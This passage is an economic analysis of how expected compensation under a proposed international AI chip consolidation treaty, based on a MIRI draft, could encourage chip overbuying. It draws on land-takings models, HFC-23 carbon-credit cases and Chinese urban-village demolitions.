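# How expected compensation affects AI chip buying before a consolidation treaty

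## The proposal to consolidate AI chips and what owners would lose

AI chips are processors used to train and run AI models. Most of them are in data centres, and their owners mostly decide what runs on them. A consolidation treaty would limit that control. It is an international agreement that would require owners to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in declared, monitored facilities. The reasoning is that the most capable AI systems need thousands of chips, so governments that monitor the chips could detect and stop an attempt to train a system they consider too dangerous. No such treaty exists. If one came into force, it would cost chip owners money, and governments would have to decide whether to compensate them for any of the loss. The compensation owners expect may affect how many chips they buy beforehand.

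### What the draft treaty requires

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft of a consolidation treaty. Its authors wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers regard AI far beyond human ability as a threat of extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body coordinates inspections.

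The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The treaty covers any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory, whether in one building or networked together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is above what nearly all individuals own. The authors also based it on how much training such a cluster could do. They estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the level above which the draft bans training.

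Once the treaty enters into force, Article V gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every cluster above the threshold. The chips still belong to their owners, and a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where it is if its operator can fit it with the necessary security and monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. An appendix sets out a slower timetable for small clusters, under which national authorities are expected to keep tracking down those of 16 to 100 chips for up to two years.

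Owners may still use monitored chips to run existing models for customers (inference) and to train small models, below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, without asking anyone. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve each training run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is banned, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. (Further training of models that predate the treaty has its own, lower limit.) The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which the proposal places near the state of the art of August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. So the draft would prohibit the use for which many of the largest clusters exist.

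### What an owner could lose

Restricted use is probably the largest loss for the largest owners. Its size depends on a chip's monitored value, which is what the chip is worth to its owner when it may do only permitted work under inspection. If a chip already answers customers' queries on an existing model, its monitored value could be close to its full value. It could be far lower for a chip in a cluster that a company built to train its next model, since the company paid for fast connections between chips that inference mostly doesn't need. The technical body could also cap the bandwidth between chips, slow the chips down or limit their numerical precision. Where it cannot verify what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and their monitored value is then only what the owner hopes to earn after switching them back on.

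Chips would also be harder to resell. Sales within the coalition have a presumption of approval, but each transfer needs two weeks' notice and the technical body's consent, and sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. However, the draft also lets the coalition's Executive Council limit annual chip production, and scarcity might prop up the price of chips that owners already hold. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

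Relocation mainly affects small and medium-sized owners. Scher and colleagues do not consider it overly burdensome, because renting computing power remotely is already normal in cloud computing. That seems right for an owner who would have been content with a cloud service, but less convincing for a university or hospital that bought its own machines to keep its data on site. Relocation also leaves the owner with cooling equipment, a power connection and perhaps a building that are worth much less without the chips.

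The draft does not require forced sales, but a national government could choose them as its way of carrying out the treaty. An owner would then lose the difference between what the chips were worth and what the government paid. A private owner could also lose the full value of its chips if its government decided to withdraw from the treaty, because a withdrawing state must first hand its covered clusters and chip-making equipment over to control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

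The draft's other rules on destruction cover chips that are broken, surplus or at the end of their service. These count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission, so the owner loses the scrap and second-hand value. The authors considered destroying all existing chips, which would lengthen the time a state needed to build a dangerous system after breaking the agreement, but decided that this gain was not clearly worth the cost. A buyer who worries about a stricter treaty would have to give some weight to the possibility that all existing chips would be destroyed.

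As an invented example, suppose a firm owns 1,000 H100s that would be worth $30 million without a treaty. Under monitoring they are worth $20 million, and moving them costs $1 million, so the firm loses $11 million. If the government pays it $5.5 million, the relief share (the fraction of the loss that compensation covers) is one half.

### What the draft provides by way of payment

Article V does not require compensation for chip owners. Scher and colleagues discuss compensation in their commentary on the article and in the appendix on locating chips. In the appendix, they suggest that governments may compensate those who consolidate their chips early. A government could buy chips outright and place them in a monitored facility, or it could let owners keep their chips and offer inducements, such as subsidised electricity, for housing them there. It might also buy broken chips at a reduced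 price so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored site. They do not specify a price for working chips or a date for valuing them, and both would matter a great deal because the chips lose value quickly.

The commentary adds that the United States might consolidate chips through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner. Whether American law would require payment for restrictions short of seizure is a separate question.

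The appendix treats compensation mainly as a way to find chips. It rates how useful each method would be to national authorities in collecting chips from clusters of different sizes. The table below lists the ratings for storage and compensation programmes, along with the registration date and rough cost for each cluster size. The costs assume $31,250 per chip, based on the paper's figure of $500,000 for sixteen chips.

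| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate cost at 2025 prices | When authorities would register it | Usefulness of storage and compensation programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Day 1 | No rating |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Day 1 | No rating |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | $3.1 million | Day 100 | Very useful |
| 16 | $500,000 | Year 2 | Very useful |

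The pattern makes sense if the purpose is to find hidden chips. Nobody needs to pay the owner of a 100,000-chip site to reveal it, because satellites can detect the building and its power lines, whereas sixteen chips fit easily in a back room. But the authors also note that a relatively small number of facilities house the vast majority of AI chips. The appendix therefore offers the most to owners with the fewest chips, and someone who owns billions of dollars' worth can learn little from it about what compensation to expect.

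### Legal transitions and the kinds of relief

A legal transition is a change in the law that alters the value of investments people made under the old law. Chip owners have already faced small ones. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Anyone who had bought such chips to rent to customers the rule now excludes would have immediately lost part of their investment. A consolidation treaty would be a far larger legal transition.

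Transition relief is anything that reduces owners' losses from a new rule. A government can compensate owners for all or part of the loss. It can exempt assets that people acquired before the rule or allocate later rights according to past holdings, both of which are called grandfathering. It can delay the rule so that owners have time to earn back their money, or apply it only in part. It can also offer no relief and leave owners to bear the full loss.

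The MIRI draft includes several of these forms of relief, mostly for other reasons. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents exempts small holdings. The 120 days are a delay, though a short one for equipment that owners expect to use for years. Permission to continue inference amounts to partial application, and it may be the most valuable relief in money terms because it lets the chips keep some value under monitoring. Outright purchase and cheap electricity are forms of payment.

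Chip buyers can see a treaty coming, so its treatment of owners' losses may affect their decisions before it takes effect. The draft makes advance notice almost certain. It calls for governments to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force, predicts that AI companies that know of the agreement will install security measures early, and outlines a path to it that begins with joint declarations and confidential disclosures. A firm or state that ordered chips during those stages would have some view of its chances of being paid, exempted or left with the loss. The prospect of relief might lead it to order more chips than it otherwise would, and some kinds of relief might do this more than others. Economists have studied such effects for land, fisheries and pollution, but no published study appears to have applied their work to AI chips, so its implications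 for chips have to be inferred.

### How much owners are spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to *AI capex boom* (2026), an editorial in the Indian financial newspaper Business Standard. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running count on an analyst's blog, puts the quarter at over $210 billion and the four firms' combined guidance for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of that guidance, Alphabet for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion.

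Some of this money goes to buildings and power equipment, and the published totals do not separate it from spending on chips. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* cites a podcast interview in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that his company receives about 40% of the major cloud providers' capital spending. Applied to the four firms' guidance, that comes to roughly $290 billion a year. This figure gives only an order of magnitude, because it relies on a seller's estimate and leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves.

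Forecasts for 2027 are even higher. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Companies other than the four firms are buying too. SpaceX plans to put $278 billion into its Colossus data centres in 2027, up from a budget of $88.1 billion for 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua's summary of results season, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. States also buy, directly or through companies they own. According to The National, Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, aims for more than six gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034, and Abu Dhabi is planning a five-gigawatt campus costing more than $30 billion.

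The four firms spent about $2.25 billion a day in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend about $270 billion over the 120 days that the draft allows for consolidation. If governments negotiated in public for a year, purchases in that year could approach or pass a trillion dollars. Even if expected relief changed buying only slightly, the difference would then be tens of billions of dollars.

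Some evidence suggests that buyers are becoming more sensitive to risk. The four firms lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting their third-quarter results, which Business Standard attributes to worry about AI spending and its returns. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Companies that depend on outside money for their chips have to satisfy investors about what those chips will be worth later. Investors could begin to consider how a treaty would treat chip owners, though the worries they have stated so far are commercial.

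### Where international talks stand

The United States and China are holding talks on AI incidents and model testing rather than on chip consolidation. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. President Trump said at the time that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents and share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

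Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to Bessent's account to the broadcaster CNBC, they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xi also called for joint work against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The summit's documents concerned other subjects. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) lists the Shenzhen Outlook, three papers on trade, connectivity and innovation, and a declaration by Russia, China and the United States that nuclear war must never be fought. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* names AI chips and export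 controls among the main unresolved disputes, and says that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these government statements proposes consolidating AI chips in monitored facilities or compensating their owners. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. According to Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*, he told reporters the day after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies must not build data centres abroad and would face a "tremendous tax" if they did. That rule would keep chips inside the United States but would not subject them to inspection.

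Some American legislators want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Her party takes control of Congress in January 2027. In the remarks VOA quotes, she mentions neither chips nor payment. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and the Shenzhen summit gave buyers little reason to think that had changed. As of late 2026, no government has officially offered chip buyers compensation or ruled it out.

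## How an expected payment changes the decision to buy a chip

A chip buyer who expects compensation has less to lose from a consolidation treaty, so some chips become worth buying that otherwise would not be. Economists worked out the size of this effect for land, which governments often take to build roads and parks. Their model carries over to chips with few changes. It implies that compensation distorts buying through the extra payment an owner gets for buying one more chip, not through the total the owner receives.

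### The model for land

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, asked when it is efficient for a government to pay for land it takes. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, give a simplified version of the 1984 model. An owner spends x dollars improving a piece of land, which makes the land worth V(x), and each further dollar adds less value than the one before. The owner must commit to this irreversible spending before learning whether the government will take the land. The government takes the land with probability q and, if it does, pays the owner C(x).

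If the government takes the land for a road, the improvements are wasted. A dollar of improvements is therefore useful to society only with probability 1−q, and the efficient owner keeps spending until

(1−q)V′(x) = 1

where V′(x) is the value that one more dollar adds to the land. But a real owner also counts the compensation, and stops where

(1−q)V′(x) + qC′(x) = 1

Here C′(x) is the extra compensation that one more dollar of spending brings. The two conditions agree only if C′(x) is zero.

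In an invented example, spending x thousand dollars on a plot makes it worth 40√x thousand. With no risk of a taking, the owner should spend $400,000, which makes the plot worth $800,000. If there is a one-in-four chance of a taking, the efficient amount falls to $225,000. An owner who expects the government to pay full market value will still spend $400,000, because they receive the plot's full value whether or not it is taken. Given the chance that the improvements are wasted, the extra $175,000 of spending costs society $25,000 more than its expected benefit. If the government instead promises $600,000 in the event of a taking, whatever the owner has built, the owner spends $225,000, the same as with no compensation.

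Many economists call this the "no-compensation result", because paying nothing is one way to make C′ zero. The name is a little misleading, since a large fixed payment also makes C′ zero. *Land Use Incentives*, a chapter in a 2011 book on eminent domain, similarly describes the result as a convenient straw man and the original analysis as subtler. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro found that zero compensation is efficient, and full compensation inefficient, only when the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land.

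### The same model for chips

A consolidation treaty would mostly restrict chips rather than seize them, but this makes little difference to the model. Miceli and Segerson point out that economists in this field treat seizure and regulation alike, because both impose a cost on the owner for a public benefit. Courts in the United States, however, almost always require payment for a seizure and rarely for a regulation, so a chip buyer might reasonably expect more compensation from a forced sale than from an inspection regime.

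Suppose a buyer can purchase k chips at a price of p each and thinks a treaty will come with probability q. Without a treaty the chips are worth V(k). With one they are worth their monitored value, S(k), and the owner receives compensation of C(k). If we set aside any harm that extra chips do to other people, efficient buying continues until the last chip's expected value equals its price:

(1−q)V′(k) + qS′(k) = p

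The buyer adds the compensation and continues until

(1−q)V′(k) + q[S′(k) + C′(k)] = p

The difference between the two is qC′(k), the chance of a treaty multiplied by the extra compensation that one more chip would bring. It works like a discount on the price. If an extra chip would bring its owner $5,000 under a treaty with a one-in-ten chance of happening, the buyer behaves as though every chip were $500 cheaper.

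The monitored value S(k) has no counterpart in the land model, where the owner keeps nothing after a taking. S(k) reduces the distortion because a government has little loss to compensate when a chip keeps most of its value under monitoring.

If compensation covers a fixed relief share r of the loss, then C(k) = r[V(k) − S(k)], and the buyer's condition becomes

[1 − q(1−r)]V′(k) + q(1−r)S′(k) = p

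This is the efficient condition with q(1−r) in place of q. A buyer who sees a 20% chance of a treaty and expects compensation for half the loss therefore buys as many chips as one who sees a 10% chance and expects no compensation. A buyer who expects full compensation buys as if there were no chance of a treaty.

An expected payment that does not grow with a firm's holdings gives it no added reason to buy another chip. For example, the firm with 1,000 H100s would lose $11 million and recover half of it. If the government pays $5,500 per chip, buying another chip adds $5,500 to the firm's claim. If it instead pays a fixed $5.5 million, the firm receives the same total for its 1,000 chips, but buying another adds nothing. A government might fix the payment by basing it on the firm's holdings on a date that has already passed.

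A fixed payment can still encourage people to buy chips if they must own some to qualify. If a government paid a flat sum to everyone with a cluster above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, owners already above the threshold would have no reason to add chips. But someone with 15 H100s would have a good reason to buy two more, and a firm with one large cluster might register it as several. To avoid these incentives, the payment can't depend on any choice the owner can still make.

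### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a single chip and does not discount later income. The chip costs $30,000 and earns its owner $12,000 before the date a treaty might take effect. After that date, it is worth $20,000 without a treaty and $8,000 under monitoring. The chance of a treaty is 20%.

Without relief, the chip's expected value is $12,000 + 0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $8,000, or $29,600. That is $400 less than it costs, so nobody should buy it. A treaty would cost the owner $12,000 ($20,000 − $8,000), and each tenth of that loss the owner expects to recover adds $240 to the chip's expected value.

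| What the owner expects under a treaty | Payment | Expected value of the chip | Worth buying at $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | $0 | $29,600 | No |
| One sixth of the loss | $2,000 | $30,000 | Breaks even |
| Half of the loss | $6,000 | $30,800 | Yes |
| All of the loss | $12,000 | $32,000 | Yes |
| Enough to restore the purchase price | $22,000 | $34,000 | Yes |

A relief share of one sixth is enough to change the decision. A buyer who cares only about averages would value a one-in-six chance of full compensation the same as a guaranteed one-sixth share, so even vague talk of fair treatment could have some effect on purchases that are already close to worthwhile.

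The chip is a case of overbuilding, since its expected value to society is below its cost and the owner buys it only because of the relief. However, society's expected loss is just $400. With full cover, the government expects to pay out $2,400 per chip (a fifth of $12,000), of which $2,000 becomes the buyer's profit. That $2,000 is a transfer rather than a waste, though taxpayers may object to it. More is wasted on worse chips. If other chips would lose the same amount under a treaty, full cover would make it worthwhile to buy any with an expected value above $27,600, so society's expected loss could be up to $2,400 per chip.

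Restoring the purchase price is worse than full cover because it compensates owners for ordinary depreciation as well as for the treaty. By the treaty date the chip would be worth only $20,000 even if no treaty came, so an owner who receives $30,000 from the government is $10,000 better off with a treaty than without one. Under every other rule in the table except full cover, a more likely treaty makes the chip less attractive. Under this one, raising the chance of a treaty from 20% to 50% raises the chip's expected value from $34,000 to $37,000.

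The result also depends on how likely buyers think a treaty is. At a 10% chance, the chip is worth $30,800 without any relief, so the buyer would purchase it anyway. At 50%, the purchase is worthwhile only if the relief share is at least two thirds. In general, relief matters for chips that are near break-even, and the number of these depends on how quickly the value of extra chips falls as a firm buys more.

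Treating relief as a discount gives a rough estimate of the total effect. If buyers see a 20% chance of a treaty, full cover is worth $2,400 a chip, or 8% of the price. The four largest cloud firms may be paying Nvidia about $290 billion a year. If an 8% discount led them to order 8% more chips, and manufacturers could supply them, they would spend about $23 billion a year more. If buyers think the chance of a treaty is 1%, the discount is $120 a chip and the extra spending is a little over $1 billion a year. The lower figure seems closer to the situation in late 2026, given the state of international talks. The effect would grow as a treaty became more likely, which is also when governments would begin talking about compensation.

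### When building changes the chance of a treaty

The analysis so far assumes that chip purchases don't affect the chance of a treaty. The assumption matters because, as Blume and colleagues found, neither zero nor full compensation is efficient in general when the government's decision to take land depends on how owners have used it.

In Miceli and Segerson's version, a benevolent government learns how valuable a public project would be only after the owner has built. It takes the land if the project is worth more than the land in private use. Building more makes the land more valuable, so a taking becomes less likely. An owner who expects compensation below the land's value therefore has a reason to build too much, to avoid a taking, while one who expects compensation above it has a reason to build too little, in the hope of being bought out. Society gains nothing from either, because a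 small change in building only affects takings where the project and the land are worth about the same.

To remove both distortions, the payment must be fixed and must equal what the land would be worth if the owner had invested efficiently, which is $600,000 in the earlier example. A fixed payment of zero no longer works because it gives the owner a reason to build defensively. Miceli and Segerson also describe an alternative by the economist Benjamin Hermalin, which lets an owner keep the land by paying the government what the public project would have been worth. An owner would do this only if the land was worth more than the project. A treaty probably could not include such a rule, because an owner who paid to keep a large cluster unmonitored would defeat the treaty's purpose.

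For chips, letting q depend on k adds one term to what a buyer gains from another chip:

−q′(k)[V(k) − S(k) − C(k)]

Here q′(k) is the change in the chance of a treaty when this buyer adds a chip, and the term in brackets is the part of the owner's loss that compensation would not cover. For most buyers q′ is practically zero, but it may not be for a firm or state that owns a large share of the world's chips.

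Suppose a firm owns a million of the example chips and expects no compensation, so a treaty would cost it $12 billion. Suppose also that buying 10,000 more would make a treaty 0.1 percentage points less likely, perhaps because more customers and investors would then depend on the chips. That reduction in risk is worth $12 million to the firm, or $1,200 per extra chip, which more than covers the $400 shortfall. An owner of 1,000 chips would gain only about $1.20 per extra chip, even if its purchase had the same influence. With full compensation, the large firm would no longer gain from making a treaty less likely, but it would gain $2,400 per extra chip from the expected payment. With half compensation, it would gain $600 per extra chip from making a treaty less likely and $1,200 from the expected payment. Only a fixed payment of about $12 billion would remove both incentives.

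The effect could also run the other way. In the land model, the value of the road doesn't depend on what the owner builds, but the case for a consolidation treaty probably gets stronger as the number of unmonitored chips grows. If a very large order alarmed governments and made a treaty more likely, an uncompensated owner would have a reason to hold back, while an owner who expected the full purchase price would have a reason to go ahead, since a treaty would then be profitable. I know of no evidence on which direction is more realistic for chips, and it may differ between an American cloud company and a state that decides for itself whether to sign.

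Compensation may also affect the government's own decision. A government has "fiscal illusion" if it counts only what it has to pay and ignores owners' losses. In the land model, such a government takes too much land when it doesn't have to pay for it, so Blume and colleagues conclude that additional compensation may be necessary. Miceli and Segerson report that Fischel and Shapiro (1989) combined this problem with the overbuilding problem and found that the best relief share was between zero and one. A chip treaty would involve a similar tension. Full cover for ten million of the example chips would cost $120 billion, and each extra chip bought because of the promised payment would add $12,000. A government that could barely afford the treaty when negotiations began might be unable to afford it by the time they ended.

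### Whether taxes cancel the effect

Owners may have to help fund the compensation themselves. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, argues that this can eliminate the problem. In his variation on Fischel and Shapiro's model, a government takes some plots of land at random and pays their owners a fixed proportion of market value. It balances its budget by raising the money through a property tax on the remaining plots.

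Suppose there are 100 plots, each worth $500,000, and the government takes 20 of them at full market value. It needs $10 million, so it taxes the other 80 plots at 25%. One owner is considering an improvement that would add $100,000 to a plot's market value. There is a 20% chance that the government takes the plot and pays an extra $100,000 for the improvement, which is worth $20,000 to the owner on average. There is an 80% chance that the owner keeps the plot and pays an extra $25,000 in tax, which costs $20,000 on average. The two cancel, so the owner invests efficiently. If the government paid only half of market value, the tax rate would be 12.5% and the two would still cancel, so the share of market value it pays makes no difference to investment.

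Miceli's result requires an owner's tax bill to rise with that owner's own investment. Knowing that taxes pay for compensation is not enough to stop owners from overbuilding. In Fischel and Shapiro's model, owners also pay for compensation through taxes, but each owner's bill depends on how much owners in general have invested, and they still overbuild. Miceli's result also requires the government to choose plots without regard to what is on them, compensation to be proportional to market value, and the tax to fall on the same market value.

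For chips, most of these conditions look unlikely to hold. A national government would probably fund compensation from general taxes or borrowing. A firm that paid 1% of all taxes would then bear about $120 of each additional $12,000 it claimed and keep $11,880, so the added tax would barely change its decision to buy. Borrowing would further weaken the link between receiving compensation and paying for it, because chips lose value within a few years and the people repaying the debt might never have owned any. Payments also might not be proportional to the chips' value. According to the MIRI appendix, compensation would be most useful for small clusters that are hard to find.

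More fundamentally, a land taking affects only some owners, so the others can pay to compensate them, whereas a treaty would affect every large cluster at the same time. If a government taxed monitored chips to compensate their owners, and each chip had lost the same amount, every owner would pay $12,000 per chip and get $12,000 back. Buyers would have no reason to overbuild, but they would also receive no net compensation.

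A government could try to recreate Miceli's result with a levy on new chips, which would essentially be an insurance premium. In the worked example, full cover is worth $2,400 to the buyer, so a $2,400 levy would bring the chip's expected value back down to $29,600 and the buyer would not buy it. But to set the levy correctly, the government would have to know how likely buyers think a treaty is. If it assumed a 10% chance and charged $1,200 while buyers expected 20%, the chip would be worth $30,800 after the levy and they would still buy it. The money raised would also fall far short if the treaty came, because every claim would arrive at once and $2,400 per chip covers only a fifth of a $12,000 loss.

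States are a partial exception because a government gains nothing by compensating itself from its own treasury, so a promise of domestic compensation should not affect its chip purchases. But if a coalition compensated its members from a common fund, a state could buy more chips and let the others pay most of the extra claim. Miceli's argument would apply again if each state's contribution rose with its chip holdings at the right rate. Negotiators could in principle write that into a treaty. I think this is the most plausible way to apply his argument to chips, though it is an inference from a model of local property taxes.

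### Plants that made waste gas to earn credits

The theory predicts that people will build more in order to be paid, but not how much more. Land takings are the obvious place to look for evidence. Chen and Yeh (2016), in *Government Expropriation Increases Economic Growth and Racial Inequality*, tested the overinvestment argument and two rival views by using the random assignment of judges to cases in US federal courts. Some kinds of judge were more likely to uphold takings than others, so some places got more permissive precedents by chance. Chen and Yeh found that these precedents led to more takings and to economic growth. The design is strong, but it mainly compares places where takings became easier with places where they did not, so it provides less evidence about what happens when owners expect a larger payment for the same taking.

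Carbon markets provide a more direct test. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could destroy this waste and sell credits for the avoided emissions. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, 19 such projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all those issued. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, so a factory could make money by producing more waste.

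At a 2005 meeting in Montreal, the Kyoto parties acknowledged that credits for new factories could raise production of both gases, according to SourceWatch's wiki page *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*. The mechanism had safeguards meant to hold each project to a realistic baseline, but doubts persisted. Calel (2011) traces these doubts to two papers that Michael Wara published in 2007, and describes the debate before 2011 as mostly suspicion and speculation.

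Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, provided the first systematic evidence. He used the projects' own data to compare periods when a factory could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 with periods when it could not, and found that factories produced significantly less of the gas when no credits were available. Differences between clean and dirty producers cannot easily explain this result, because the comparison follows the same kind of factory through both conditions. Calel found the evidence compelling and concluded that the safeguards had failed.

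The campaign group EIA (2010) had described a similar pattern, based on the factories' submissions. Two factories made less waste in periods without credits and more once credits became available. At many others, production matched the amount eligible for credits. This second pattern is relevant to the model because factories received no payment for units above the limit on eligible output. They seem to have increased production while each additional unit brought a payment, and stopped when it no longer did. EIA was campaigning to change the rules, however, and Schneider's study is better evidence.

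The overall damage may not have been large. Munnings, Leard and Bento, in a paper for the research institute Resources for the Future, tried to measure how many credits the factories should have received. Carbon Pulse reports that they found some factories had raised production between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines, and later received far too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. Whether they did matters for the climate, but less for chips. If a treaty shared out payments according to past holdings, it would matter a great deal whether owners had raised their holdings in the baseline years. The factories' motives in 2001–2004 are less clear than in Schneider's comparison, because ordinary growth in demand could also explain some of the increase.

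In a second case, Russian factories earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in industrialised countries. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied three large projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another greenhouse gas. In 2011 all three removed safeguards from their project documents and produced more waste gas than ever before, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that at least two plants made more waste without a corresponding increase in their main products. If the cause had been higher demand for refrigerant, both should have risen.

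This is a before-and-after comparison of three projects with no control group, so it cannot rule out every other cause. Kollmuss herself said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the finding. Still, the timing is hard to attribute to coincidence, because all three projects changed at once, after a limit was removed.

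I would be cautious about using these results to predict the size of any effect on chips. A factory with credits knew it would be paid, and at peak prices each credit brought in more than 24 times the cost of destroying the gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* quotes Schneider as saying a single tonne of the gas could earn thousands of credits. The chip buyer in the worked example has to spend $30,000 for a one-in-five chance of receiving $12,000. The two situations would be more alike if a treaty were certain and the government paid more for chips than they cost on the open market. For instance, if it paid the original $30,000 for any working chip when second-hand ones sold for $20,000, traders could buy old chips just to hand them in.

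### Houses built before demolition

Chinese cities have demolished many "urban villages", old rural settlements that the cities grew around, and compensated the residents with money or new homes. *Effects of housing demolition on health and medical utilization* cites a 2011 household survey in which the average compensation was 179,600 yuan, more than eight times the average person's disposable income that year. If the payment depends on how much is built on a plot, residents who expect demolition have a strong reason to build more.

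In Liuzhou, a city in south-west China, scammers put up scores of shoddy houses, most more than three storeys high, to get compensation in a village due for redevelopment, according to Zhou in *‘Tofu-dregs’ village errected in southwest China to gouge government for compensation*. The local government would pay only for genuine homes, and it hired some 600 workers to pull the fake ones down. In a village near Shanghai, some residents told state television they thought land with buildings might attract about ten times as much compensation as bare land, Shanghai Daily reported. Officials had not confirmed any such rate, and some owners said their new buildings were for farming.

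These are anecdotes from places where the building was blatant enough to attract reporters. No published study appears to have compared construction in villages that expected demolition with construction in similar villages that did not. Residents of urban villages also build to rent rooms to migrant workers, so a new storey is not necessarily built for compensation. Still, the cases suggest that people will respond to rumoured payments as well as official ones, and that they will spend money on things that have little use except to claim compensation.

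It can also be hard for a government to refuse to pay once the buildings are there. *Legalizing Illegal Construction* (Ren, 2025) examines how officials in Guangzhou dealt with unauthorised buildings in two urban villages, Lijiao and Kangle. The rules were inconsistent and legally ambiguous, and the outcomes for demolition and compensation varied. A resident who built without permission could neither count on being paid nor rule it out. In the model, that uncertainty lowers the expected relief share but keeps it above zero.

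Inspectors would have a harder job with chips than with houses. Officials in Liuzhou could look at a badly built house and conclude that nobody meant to live in it. A chip bought for the compensation is physically identical to one bought for use, and its owner can easily keep it running until the inspectors arrive.

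## The case against compensation and the insurance argument for it

Expected compensation leads owners to buy some chips that aren't worth their cost, but it also protects them from a loss that a few could not survive. Whether a government should pay depends partly on who else could bear that loss. Opponents of compensation argue that shareholders and insurers can bear it more cheaply than taxpayers. Supporters answer that some owners have nobody to share the loss with and no insurer willing to cover it.

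### The case against relief

Before the late 1970s, most legal scholars condemned laws that upset past transactions, and economists tended to favour compensating the losers. Michael Graetz, a tax lawyer, challenged both views in a 1977 article, which *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen, 2010) describes as a turning point. Graetz's main example was the American tax exemption for interest on municipal bonds. If Congress repealed it, someone who had just bought a thirty-year bond would lose almost all of the tax benefit. But the buyer knew that Congress could change the law, and could have paid less for the bond to allow for that. Graetz thought investors could probably bear this risk and spread it through markets at a lower cost than the government could spread it among taxpayers.

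In *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985), Graetz also rejects the argument that people deserve relief because they expected the old law to last. Investors expect protection largely because Congress has usually given it, so their expectations cannot show that Congress should keep giving it.

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) extended the argument to every kind of change in government policy, from court rulings to takings of land. His later restatement, *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003), explains the steps most clearly, starting with floods. People should build less on a flood plain than on high ground, and they will if they bear their own losses. Anyone who fears ruin can buy insurance, but the insurer charges more for a bigger building, so the owner still pays for the extra risk. If the government covers flood losses for free, nobody pays that charge and people build too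 much there.

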